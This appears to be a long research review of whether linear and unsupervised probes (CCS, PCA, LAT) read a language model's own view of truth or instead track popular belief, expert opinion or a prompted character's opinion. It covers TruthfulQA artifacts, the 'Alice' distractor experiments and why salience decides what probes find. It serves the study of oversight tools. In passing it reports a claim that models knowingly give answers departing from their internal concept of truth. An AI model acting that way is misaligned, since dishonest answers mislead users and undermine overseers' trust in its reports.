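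Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested transfer more directly and got a much worse result. They trained a similar probe on TruthfulQA, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of a difference-in-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. They also fine-tuned the whole model to judge TruthfulQA answers, which allows far more freedom than training a linear probe, but accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 56.5%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% both on TruthfulQA and on the other datasets.

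The fine-tuned model's failure suggests that the problem lies in TruthfulQA, not in the limits of linear probes, and that anything trained to predict the dataset's labels learns cues that don't exist elsewhere. So high accuracy from a probe trained and tested on TruthfulQA is poor evidence that the probe tracks truth, or that it doesn't track popular belief.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they trained a probe on over 40 datasets at once. The probe was about 70% accurate on kinds of task it had not seen, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good performance. Training on varied datasets makes it harder for the quirks of any one to dominate, but it doesn't remove quirks that many of them share. An obvious possible source of shared quirks is GPT-4, which wrote the false answers for many of the datasets. Namjoo and colleagues found an extreme quirk in another dataset,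 HaluEval, whose false answers average 11.2 words and whose true ones average 2.3. Their six-feature classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.973.

### Probes trained on other questions

A fairer test is to find a truth direction using ordinary questions and then apply it to misconceptions, where tracking truth should give different results from tracking popular belief. The probe also can't have picked up patterns in TruthfulQA's answers, because it wasn't trained on them.

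In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used directions in the activations of Llama 2's chat versions to choose among the answers in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Their method, LAT, looks for a main direction of variation without using labels. They needed a few labels afterwards to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true". They tested three directions separately. One came from 50 school science questions, another from five question-answer pairs that a Llama model had written with varying degrees of truthfulness, and the third from the six sample questions in TruthfulQA's own prompt, each paired with a false answer from the same model.

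| Llama 2 chat model | Most probable answer | Answer the model rates as truest | Three LAT directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0%, 58.9%, 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6%, 53.1%, 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9%, 69.8%, 69.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that a truth direction does more than favour common falsehoods. The 70-billion-parameter model's directions were right about two thirds of the time or more. Guessing among the five or six options per question would be right less than a quarter of the time, and a direction that preferred the misconception would do even worse. The first column also strengthens the earlier case against sentence probability, because choosing the most probable answer was right only 29.9% of the time in the same model. Lin and colleagues designed these questions so that the probable answer would often be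 false.

Style probably contributes something to these scores. These are the multiple-choice questions that TurnTrout showed how to game, but the odd-one-out trick requires comparing the options, and a single direction derived from other questions is unlikely to encode that comparison. A general preference for denials and hedging is more plausible. The directions based on machine-written falsehoods might reflect this preference if the model wrote false answers more boldly than true ones. The school science questions are less likely to have this problem, and the direction derived from them did nearly as well. Repeating the test on the 476 cleaned pairs would be an easy way to measure how much style contributes.

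Zou and colleagues go further, arguing that larger models have a better internal concept of truth and that the low scores in the first column mostly reflect dishonesty, with the models knowingly giving answers that depart from that concept. But the first column only records which answer a model rates as the most probable text. A model can give a superstition a high probability because people often repeat it, without asserting that it is true. When Zou and colleagues asked the largest model how true each answer was, its accuracy almost doubled, to 59.2%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking worked slightly better than using one of the three directions.

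Majority opinion could also explain the result. If the true answer is the most popular option on about 70% of TruthfulQA questions, a probe that tracked majority opinion would do as well as the best direction here. That figure is plausible because the set includes questions about superstitions, such as vampires and broken mirrors, that most people probably don't believe.

A different kind of evidence suggests that models encode whether a claim is widely believed separately from whether it is true. In work on historical figures, Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating what people in an era believed from what they considered false was nearly at right angles to the truth direction.

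### A truthful type of author

If probes do pick out true answers to misconception questions, the model must have learned the difference from something in its training text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that it learned from differences between sources. For example, the CDC, the US public-health agency, writes that vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars writes that they cause cancer. Reliable sources resemble each other in style and in the facts they accept, though none is reliable about everything. A model that groups them together can therefore predict what they would say about a new topic. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona and propose that a model infers from its input which persona is writing, then continues the text as that persona would.

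Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a probe could predict, before a model answered a question, whether the answer would be truthful. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and applied the probe to its activations at the end of each question. The best layer gave an F1 score of about 65%, which is above chance but modest. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for the unequal numbers of truthful and untruthful answers. Because the probe used only activations from the question, it can't have detected whether an answer was true. Joshi and colleagues think it detected the question's style or a false assumption in its wording.

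They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after, while training on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Human evaluators rated 32% truthful before training on true answers and 58% after. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not help. If training on true answers about one topic, such as blood type and personality, makes a model more accurate about another, such as the climate, the model must have learned something more general than the individual facts.

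That general lesson could be "answer like a reliable source", but it could also be "say no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so they also tested the models on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BigBench. Training on true answers raised accuracy only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about ten points, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that models can transfer an untruthful manner between datasets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can transfer a truthful one.

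Joshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis in an artificial setting by training small models on equations written by several imaginary authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, two authors nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each author was truthful about different operators, so no author was reliable overall. Probes were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully with the first version, including for operators that were not in the probes' training data. In another experiment, the model was given equations in which a new author used the true meanings of three operators, and it had to predict how that author would use a fourth. It predicted the true meaning only if its training data contained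 a group of generally truthful authors.

The model had computed both the true and the false answer before it gave its own. One probe recovered the true answer from the activations at the equals sign with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the author, and another recovered the false answer with 79% to 96%. Control probes trained to predict the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. At least in this small model, the activations encode the answer each group of authors would give, and a probe could track either one.

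In this experiment, the "true" meaning of an invented symbol is the one that a certain group of authors tends to use. Nothing else makes addition a more accurate reading than subtraction, so a probe that succeeds here is detecting that group. If large models acquire their truth directions in the same way, those directions would track what reliable-sounding sources assert. They would mark most popular myths as false, because medical agencies and encyclopedias reject them. This would explain why Zou and colleagues' directions worked on misconceptions, even if the models represent nothing about truth beyond what such sources write.

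Ravfogel and colleagues argue that writing style is only part of the explanation. They contrast the persona account, in which a formal, encyclopedic style marks text as truthful, with a truth direction that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Models in their experiments also acquired this direction, though more slowly. This is a reason to doubt that probes detect only the style of Wikipedia, but they may still detect its contents, since the mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues describe relies on what the model has memorised from its training text.

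### The Professor Smith test

Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA to show how much unsupervised probes depend on the prompt. Each contrast pair gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, the same question and proposed answer, followed by "true" in one version and "false" in the other. They looked for a truth direction with CCS and two simpler methods: principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. Accuracy was poor with this plain prompt.

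In a second version, they began the prompt with a paragraph that Lin and colleagues had written to make models more truthful. It describes a Professor Smith who has been told to read each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A third version gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor. Both additions improved accuracy, especially for principal component analysis and k-means, and true and false answers formed clearer clusters in the activations. The effect was less consistent in the other models they tried.

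Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods respond to irrelevant details of the prompt. They argue that if a method detected the model's knowledge, telling the model to take questions literally should make no difference. Their argument seems too strong for TruthfulQA. Whether staking is a reasonable defence against vampires depends on whether the question is about folklore or the real world, and the added paragraph specifies the standard that Lin and colleagues used for their labels. Even a method that worked perfectly might need the prompt to specify which standard applies.

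The practical point still holds despite this objection. The plain prompt was a natural choice, and a researcher who used it on questions without known answers could not have discovered that another prompt worked better. The instructions were enough to improve the results without the professor, so the probes were not simply tracking the views of a learned character. The paragraph in the prompt probably changed which distinction stood out most in the activations. By mentioning myths, it may have made the activations vary more between myth and fact than along whatever distinction the methods had found before.

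### When the experts are wrong

All the labels so far come, directly or indirectly, from experts. Lin and colleagues compare their standard of truth to that of scientific articles and Wikipedia, and Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in the field accept. A probe that tracked expert opinion would therefore pass every test in this section, including a version of TruthfulQA with perfect labels and no stylistic cues that give away the answers.

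To separate truth from expert opinion, a test needs a statement that most experts get wrong. It also needs a model that could have learned or worked out the right answer, because a probe can't recover information the model lacks. Such statements are hard to find, as a recent reversal in computer science illustrates.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, at least about 2^(δn) steps for some constant δ greater than 0. Computer scientists relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted it, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key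 tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reports that the refutation came with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Suppose a researcher takes a model trained on text from before the refutation and probes the statement "3-SAT requires exponential time". A probe that reads expert opinion would score it as true. A probe that reads the model's best estimate of the truth very probably would too, because almost everything in the training text supported the statement. The statement is false, but the probe's mistake wouldn't show which of the two it was reading.

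A newer model, trained on text that reports the refutation, can represent the statement as false. But experts now reject the statement too, so a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks expert belief would both give it a low score.

The two conditions held together only for the system that found the refutation, and only briefly, from when it had a proof until other people learned of it. A low score from that system's activations during that time would have been evidence that a probe does not just follow expert opinion. But the proof would have been in the text the model was processing, so the probe might have been responding to the proof's stated conclusion. To check this, a researcher would have needed to test the probe on a convincing but faulty proof of the same conclusion as well. If the score fell only for the valid proof, the drop would be much harder to explain by expert opinion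 or by what the text stated.

The timing of the probe also limits such a test, because researchers usually read it at the end of a statement, after the model has processed the statement once. At that point, the model's activations may represent only the accepted view, even if the model could refute it through pages of written reasoning. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for claims requiring even a little counting appear only in late layers, so they are probably weak or absent for claims that take research to settle.

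Models trained only on old text could also help separate truth from popular belief. Before the 1960s, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, although evidence such as matching coastlines and fossils had already been published. Researchers could train a model on text from that period and measure how the claim scores along its truth direction. A high score would suggest that the model's representation of the claim reflected the published evidence more than the experts' rejection of it. A low score could mean that the direction tracks popular belief, or just that the model failed to infer the claim from the evidence.

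Facts settled after a model's training are easier to collect and can be labelled once the outcome is known, but most of them fail the second condition. A model trained before an election has no access to the result, so a probe could at best recover the model's forecast. False mathematical conjectures look more promising if the counterexample is simple enough for the model to check while processing the statement. The model would then have enough information to reject a claim that its training text presented as true.

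## Why do unsupervised probes pick up a character's opinion?

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find truth without labels. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite scores to opposite answers. But when Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompts, CCS usually found the opinion instead. Opinions also have the structure CCS relies on, because someone who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation. Whether a probe finds truth or opinion depends largely on which is more salient in the activations.

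### How CCS works

CCS takes a set of yes/no questions and answers each one both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, in which one is true and the other is false. The answers can also be words like "positive" and "negative", if the question is whether a film review is favourable. The language model processes both texts, and CCS uses the activation at the end of each.

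The two activations differ for at least two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. To stop a probe from relying on the last word, CCS first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This normalisation gives both groups an average of zero, so a linear probe can no longer separate them by their last word.

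This step preserves the difference between true and false answers if "Yes" is correct about as often as "No". If "Yes" were nearly always correct, the average "Yes" activation would include the effect of being true, and subtracting that average would remove the effect too. Burns and colleagues used datasets balanced in this way, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without the balance.

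CCS then trains a linear probe on the normalised activations. Let p⁺ be the probe's score for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its score for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term measures confidence, and it is zero when at least one of the scores is 0. CCS needs both terms, as these examples show:

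| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by scoring everything 0.5, and on the confidence term alone by scoring everything 0, which would mean rejecting both answers to every question.

To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

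p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the second row of the table, p̃ is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

A probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so the loss does not determine which side of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. This uses a very small amount of information from the labels, and it means that the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%.

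They also describe a way to tell, without labels, which side of the probe means "true". If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" should produce a false statement, so the side where the joined statement lands is the false one. This would not help if the probe had found a character's opinion, because a consistent character would also reject the joined statement, and the procedure would identify the side that the character rejects.

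### Why it seemed likely to find knowledge

Burns and colleagues argue that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy. This is plausible for many features. For instance, a question's topic is the same whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", so a probe that detected the topic would give the two question-answer pairs similar scores and have a high loss. If truth were one of only a few features with a low loss, researchers could examine each one to find which was truth.

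Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with six models, leaving one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, and a supervised probe was 83.7% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, even after an adjustment that made each model choose both answers equally often. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of the models' own answers did.

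One of their experiments seemed to show that CCS could ignore falsehoods in the prompt. They began each prompt with a list of absurd answers to other questions, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With this list, the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because none of the absurd answers addressed the question that CCS had to answer, so the prompt contained no rival answer for the probe to find. The list may also have confused UnifiedQA, since it did not lower the other models' accuracy nearly as much, and a list of correct answers had a similar effect.

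### Any yes/no property can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. Take any such property, and let h = 1 for the questions that have it and h = 0 for those that don't. Now consider a probe with the scores

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

For this probe, the consistency term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss is therefore 0, its lowest possible value. The probe's answer to each question is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so it reports only the chosen property.

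Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and each prompt includes a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. Let h = 1 if Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe that reports only what Alice thinks has the scores in the fourth column:

| Review | Alice's opinion | Truth-reading probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Alice-reading probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
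| Positive | Positive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the Alice-reading probe has a loss of [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. It is wrong about the review, but the loss does not depend on whether it is right. If Alice's opinions were random, this probe would be right about half the reviews and still have a loss of zero.

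The loss does rule out a cruder probe that scores 1 whenever Alice likes the film, whichever word the text ends with. For those reviews, p⁺ = p⁻ = 1 and the loss is 2. To reach zero, a probe based on Alice's opinion has to respond to whether the last word *matches* that opinion. Truth also depends on a match, since a text is true if its last word matches the review. The loss doesn't favour either kind of match over the other.

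### Any CCS probe can be turned into any classifier

The proof above uses a probe that outputs exactly 0 or 1, which a sigmoid never quite does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove more generally that, for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions into "Yes" and "No", there is another probe that has the same loss and sorts the questions that way.

They first correct a quirk in the loss. The original confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, with the odd result that a probe forced to give every text the same score would do best with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Their version treats both ends alike:

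confidence term = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

To build the new probe, go through the questions one at a time. If the original probe already gives the desired answer, keep its scores. If not, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Three things follow:

- The consistency term does not change. It was [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]², and the new scores make it [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]², which is the same number.
- The confidence term does not change, because the same four numbers appear inside the minimum.
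- The answer reverses, because p̃ becomes 1 − p̃.

For example, a probe with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has a corrected loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and answers "Yes" with p̃ = 0.85. After the replacement, the scores are 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is still 0.02, and the answer is "No" with p̃ = 0.15. If we replaced a good truth probe's scores this way for exactly the reviews Alice misjudges, we would get a probe for Alice's opinion with the same loss.

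Neither theorem determines which probe training will find. Neither guarantees that a linear probe can produce the scores it describes, since a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. For example, a classifier that answered "Yes" whenever a question had an odd number of letters would have zero loss in theory, but the activations probably contain nothing that would let a linear probe implement it.

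The theorems therefore show that a low loss is not itself evidence of having found truth. They do not directly contradict Burns and colleagues, whose claim was about the features that language models actually have. Whether CCS finds truth depends on which rival properties the model represents and which of them training favours. Farquhar and colleagues investigated this by adding rival properties to the prompts.

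### Random words

They used Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. As in their TruthfulQA test, they compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, both applied to the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair. They ran every method from 50 random starting points.

The simplest experiment used IMDb film reviews. Each text ended with "positive" or "negative", and the researchers added a random word after it, using "Banana" for both texts in half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" for both in the other half.

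Without the extra word, all three methods accurately classified Chinchilla's activations by the review's sentiment. With it, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead accurately classified pairs by whether they contained "Banana" or "Shed". The results for CCS varied with the starting point, but a substantial number of its probes separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

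The probes did not always pick up the random word. On DBpedia, a collection of short texts sorted by topic, PCA and k-means usually still found the right topic in Chinchilla, where the distinction between correct and incorrect answers was more prominent than the one between the two words. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes still picked up the random word.

The activations still contained information about the reviews' sentiment. In a plot of Chinchilla's activations, the points formed two main groups, one for each word, and sentiment divided them less prominently. Farquhar and colleagues also report that a supervised probe could recover the correct labels, but this is weaker evidence because they measured the probe's accuracy on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels.

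### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets don't have "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to their examples, but they often contain opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore went back to the plain film reviews and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each one at random.

For Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews. This time the CCS probes gave similar results from different starting points. The pattern was similar for T5-11B, the DBpedia topics and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It also appeared in every layer of Chinchilla tested. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that CCS and PCA did worse on maths solutions in Llama 3.1 8B when a character in the prompt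 agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

A single statement of Alice's opinion changed the results for the other two models, but the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL showed a clear effect only after the prompt had repeated her opinion several times. With five statements, the unsupervised methods mostly found Alice's opinion, although the CCS probes varied more. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. It may make the correct answer more salient, so that a character's opinion has to be more prominent before the probes find it instead.

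Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these probes might be tracking only whether two words in the text match, rather than Alice's opinion. For example, the words match if Alice thinks the review is positive and the text ends in "positive". Every version of the prompt states her opinion using the same word or phrase as one of the two possible endings, so both explanations predict the same scores. Stating her opinion as "Alice loved it" or "Alice walked out after ten minutes" would distinguish them, because a probe that only compared words should then fail.

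The rest of the prompt allows further explanations. It describes Alice as an expert and includes the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review and her opinion are followed by the question "What do you think?" and an answer beginning "I think it is". If everyone copies Alice, the person answering should too, so her answer is both the more probable text and the popular belief within the story. It is arguably also the true completion, since "I think it is positive" is a statement about what the speaker thinks. A probe that detected any of these properties would appear to detect Alice's opinion.

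These objections affect what we can conclude about how the model represents other people's beliefs. They matter less to someone who wants to use CCS, because a researcher trying to classify the reviews would still have ended up with a classifier for something else and, without labels, would have had no obvious way to notice.

### An opinion that the prompt only implies

Word matching can't explain the results as easily if the prompt never states Alice's answer to the test question. Farquhar and colleagues wrote such a prompt using the DBpedia texts. It gave three examples of Alice choosing between two possible topics for a text, then a new text with two more topics.

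In the ordinary version, Alice answered all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she was right about a rock album and wrong about two companies, and the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always gave wrong answers about companies. Half of the test texts were about companies, and the rest covered 13 other topics. The researchers used only those 13 topics to decide which side of each probe counted as correct. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion would therefore be right about those topics and wrong about companies.

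With the ordinary prompt, the methods found probes for Chinchilla that were accurate on both kinds of text. With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on the other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly still found the right topic.

The effect did not appear in the other two models. The probes for T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate on all topics with either prompt. For T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much more accurate on companies with either prompt, so its probes had probably learned to detect whether a text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that repeating Alice's attitude might change the result for T5-FLAN-XXL, as repetition did when the prompt stated her opinion, but they did not test this.

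This experiment rules out simple word matching better than the previous one, but it isn't a clean test of belief. According to the prompt, Alice gives the wrong answer because she wants to avoid saying "Company", not because she mistakes companies for something else. If a probe followed her, it was predicting what she would *say*, which here differs from what she believes.

The test text also ends with the words "Alice says", followed by one of the two choices. If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, a text in which she gives the wrong answer accurately reports what she says. A probe that tracked the truth of the whole sentence would therefore match Alice's answer, while one that tracked the actual topic would not. Farquhar and colleagues count only the topic as correct, which is reasonable for sorting texts by topic, but the probes they count as following Alice may have been tracking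 the truth of the whole sentence. Replacing the final line with a question about the actual topic that doesn't mention Alice would avoid this ambiguity.

Still, almost half of the probes gave one set of answers about companies and the rest gave another, although all were trained on the same data with the same method. The theorems show why the loss could not be relied on to pick the right group.

### Why the most salient property tends to win

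If the loss treats truth and opinion alike, something else must determine which one training finds. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced much of the answer to the confidence term. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the loss removed at a time, and measured their average accuracy over 30 random starting points:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
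|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term, which was supposed to identify truth, made little difference except on the IMDb reviews. Removing the confidence term lowered accuracy far more. Burns and colleagues had included that term to prevent the useless solution in which every score is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried preventing that solution in other ways, but accuracy did not recover, so the confidence term must do more than prevent it.

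A probe's output is confident when the weighted sum w·x is far from zero. Larger weights can achieve this, but if their overall size is fixed, w has to point in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore favours salient features. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on the IMDb reviews by training probes with only the confidence term, which had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles, and for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions it would nearly always be close to 0.

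This pull usually helps, because the two texts in a contrast pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other is false, so truth is often one of the most salient differences between them. But if half of the prompts state one opinion and half state the opposite, whether the ending agrees with the stated opinion may vary more than truth does. The probe will then tend to find agreement with the opinion. When the two are about equally salient, the random starting weights may determine which one the probe finds, which would explain why the anti-capitalist prompt split the CCS probes into two groups. This account also fits the earlier finding that a paragraph of instructions in the prompt changed the accuracy of unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA.

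The distraction can also be accidental. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, a standard dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS did little better than chance on it, and even its best probe reached only 68%. They also used a related method that ranks several directions, and the top one separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For example, when the event was a man cutting into a long queue, it put "I confronted him" at one end and "I smiled at him" at the other. The second direction picked the plausible answer with 70% accuracy. The model's activations contained information about which answer was right, but the emotional tone of the answers was more salient.

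### How much of the work do contrast pairs do?

If salience matters this much, a method that looks only for the most salient difference within contrast pairs should do nearly as well as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that it did in the original results. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, CCS averaged 71.2%, PCA on the differences between paired activations averaged 70.1%, and a method that looks for a direction with two distinct clusters averaged 70.2%.

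The contrast pairs therefore seem to account for most of what these methods find. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two texts have in common, and normalisation removes the effect of the last word. This leaves properties that reverse when the answer changes. In ordinary data, truth is often the largest of these, so many methods will find it. In the experiment with Alice, agreement with her was larger, and the same methods found that instead.

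Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. They say that PCA does not use consistency, so its agreement with CCS suggests that the consistency term has very little effect. They argue that if two such different methods behave alike, future methods may too.

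But PCA on contrast pairs does not ignore consistency. Let a and b be the weighted sums for the two texts in a pair, before the sigmoid. PCA chooses weights of a fixed length that maximise the variance of their difference, which is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

The first two terms are large when a and b are often far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The covariance is negative when a tends to be high where b is low, which corresponds to consistency, and subtracting a negative covariance increases the total. Schouten and Bloem use this formula to compare the methods and credit Nora Belrose and colleagues with pointing it out. CCS and PCA are therefore similar methods described in different terms. Their agreement is good evidence that CCS adds little to PCA, but weaker evidence about unsupervised methods that work on other principles.

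### One low-loss probe among many

Researchers can hope to examine the features with a low loss and pick out truth only if there are few of them. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger had already shown in 2023 that several different probes could have both a low CCS loss and high accuracy. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly.

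Twenty probes whose directions are at right angles to one another may still track the same property, because a model may encode the same information in several places. All of them could track truth, all could track popular belief, or some could track one and some the other. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on ordinary questions would distinguish these cases.

In the experiment above, a few labelled film reviews that Alice had misjudged would have been enough to identify the Alice probes. Someone using CCS on questions beyond human knowledge would have no such labelled examples, and might not know which characters or opinions to look for.

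### Would more rules exclude opinions?

A natural response is to require probes to satisfy more rules than consistency under negation, such as that the probability of "A and B" never exceeds the probability of A. Such rules can exclude a character who contradicts herself, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they will be enough, because a capable model should be able to simulate other people, and a simulated person's beliefs can be consistent even when they are false.

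Popular belief may be just as hard to exclude, because an average of consistent sets of beliefs always obeys the laws of probability. Suppose three people each have consistent beliefs, and two accept A, two accept B, and only one accepts both. A probe that reported the share of people who accept each statement would give 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for "A and B", which is consistent. A probe that reported majority verdicts would break the rules of logic, because it would accept A and B separately but reject "A and B". Real people are less consistent than those in this example, so a strict enough set of rules might detect some of their contradictions, but it would not detect a mistake that fits with everything else they believe.

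## Can better unsupervised methods single out the model's own view?

Adding more rules of logic to CCS would not stop it from finding a consistent set of false beliefs, so researchers have looked for other ways to separate what a model itself takes to be true from what a character or the public believes. They have proposed listing every candidate and choosing among them, removing distracting features, combining many probes, and searching for labels that predict one another. Some of these methods are much more accurate than CCS, but they still depend on which property is most salient to the model.

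### Could researchers list the candidates?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, argued in December 2022 that rival beliefs are a manageable problem. His argument concerns truth-like features, meaning features that behave like a probability of truth: if a statement gets p, its negation gets 1 − p. It has four steps:

1. A model consistently represents only a few such features. For an ordinary question, it may be useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so. Representing whether Bill Gates would think so is rarely useful unless the prompt mentions him.
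2. Researchers can find them all by running CCS, then searching for another low-loss feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One of the features is the model's own view.
4. Little further information is needed to pick it out. Choosing among 2ᵏ candidates takes k bits, or k yes/no answers. Burns expected to need one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

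For the last step, he suggested using questions on which people have no opinion. A probe for human belief should score these near 0.5. A probe for the view of a model that knows more than people do should give confident answers.

Burns was writing about future models, but he guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. If he was right, no probing method, however good, could have done better than human opinion on those models.

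Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, doubted the first step. Language models are good at role-play, so they might have hundreds of truth-like features, such as one for an anarcho-syndicalist's views and another for a bland liberal's. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben granted that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted to see this tested. Farquhar and colleagues also rejected the first step, since they expected models to represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people. In a separate discussion of their results, they gave a 70% chance that consistency-based unsupervised methods would not be directly helpful.

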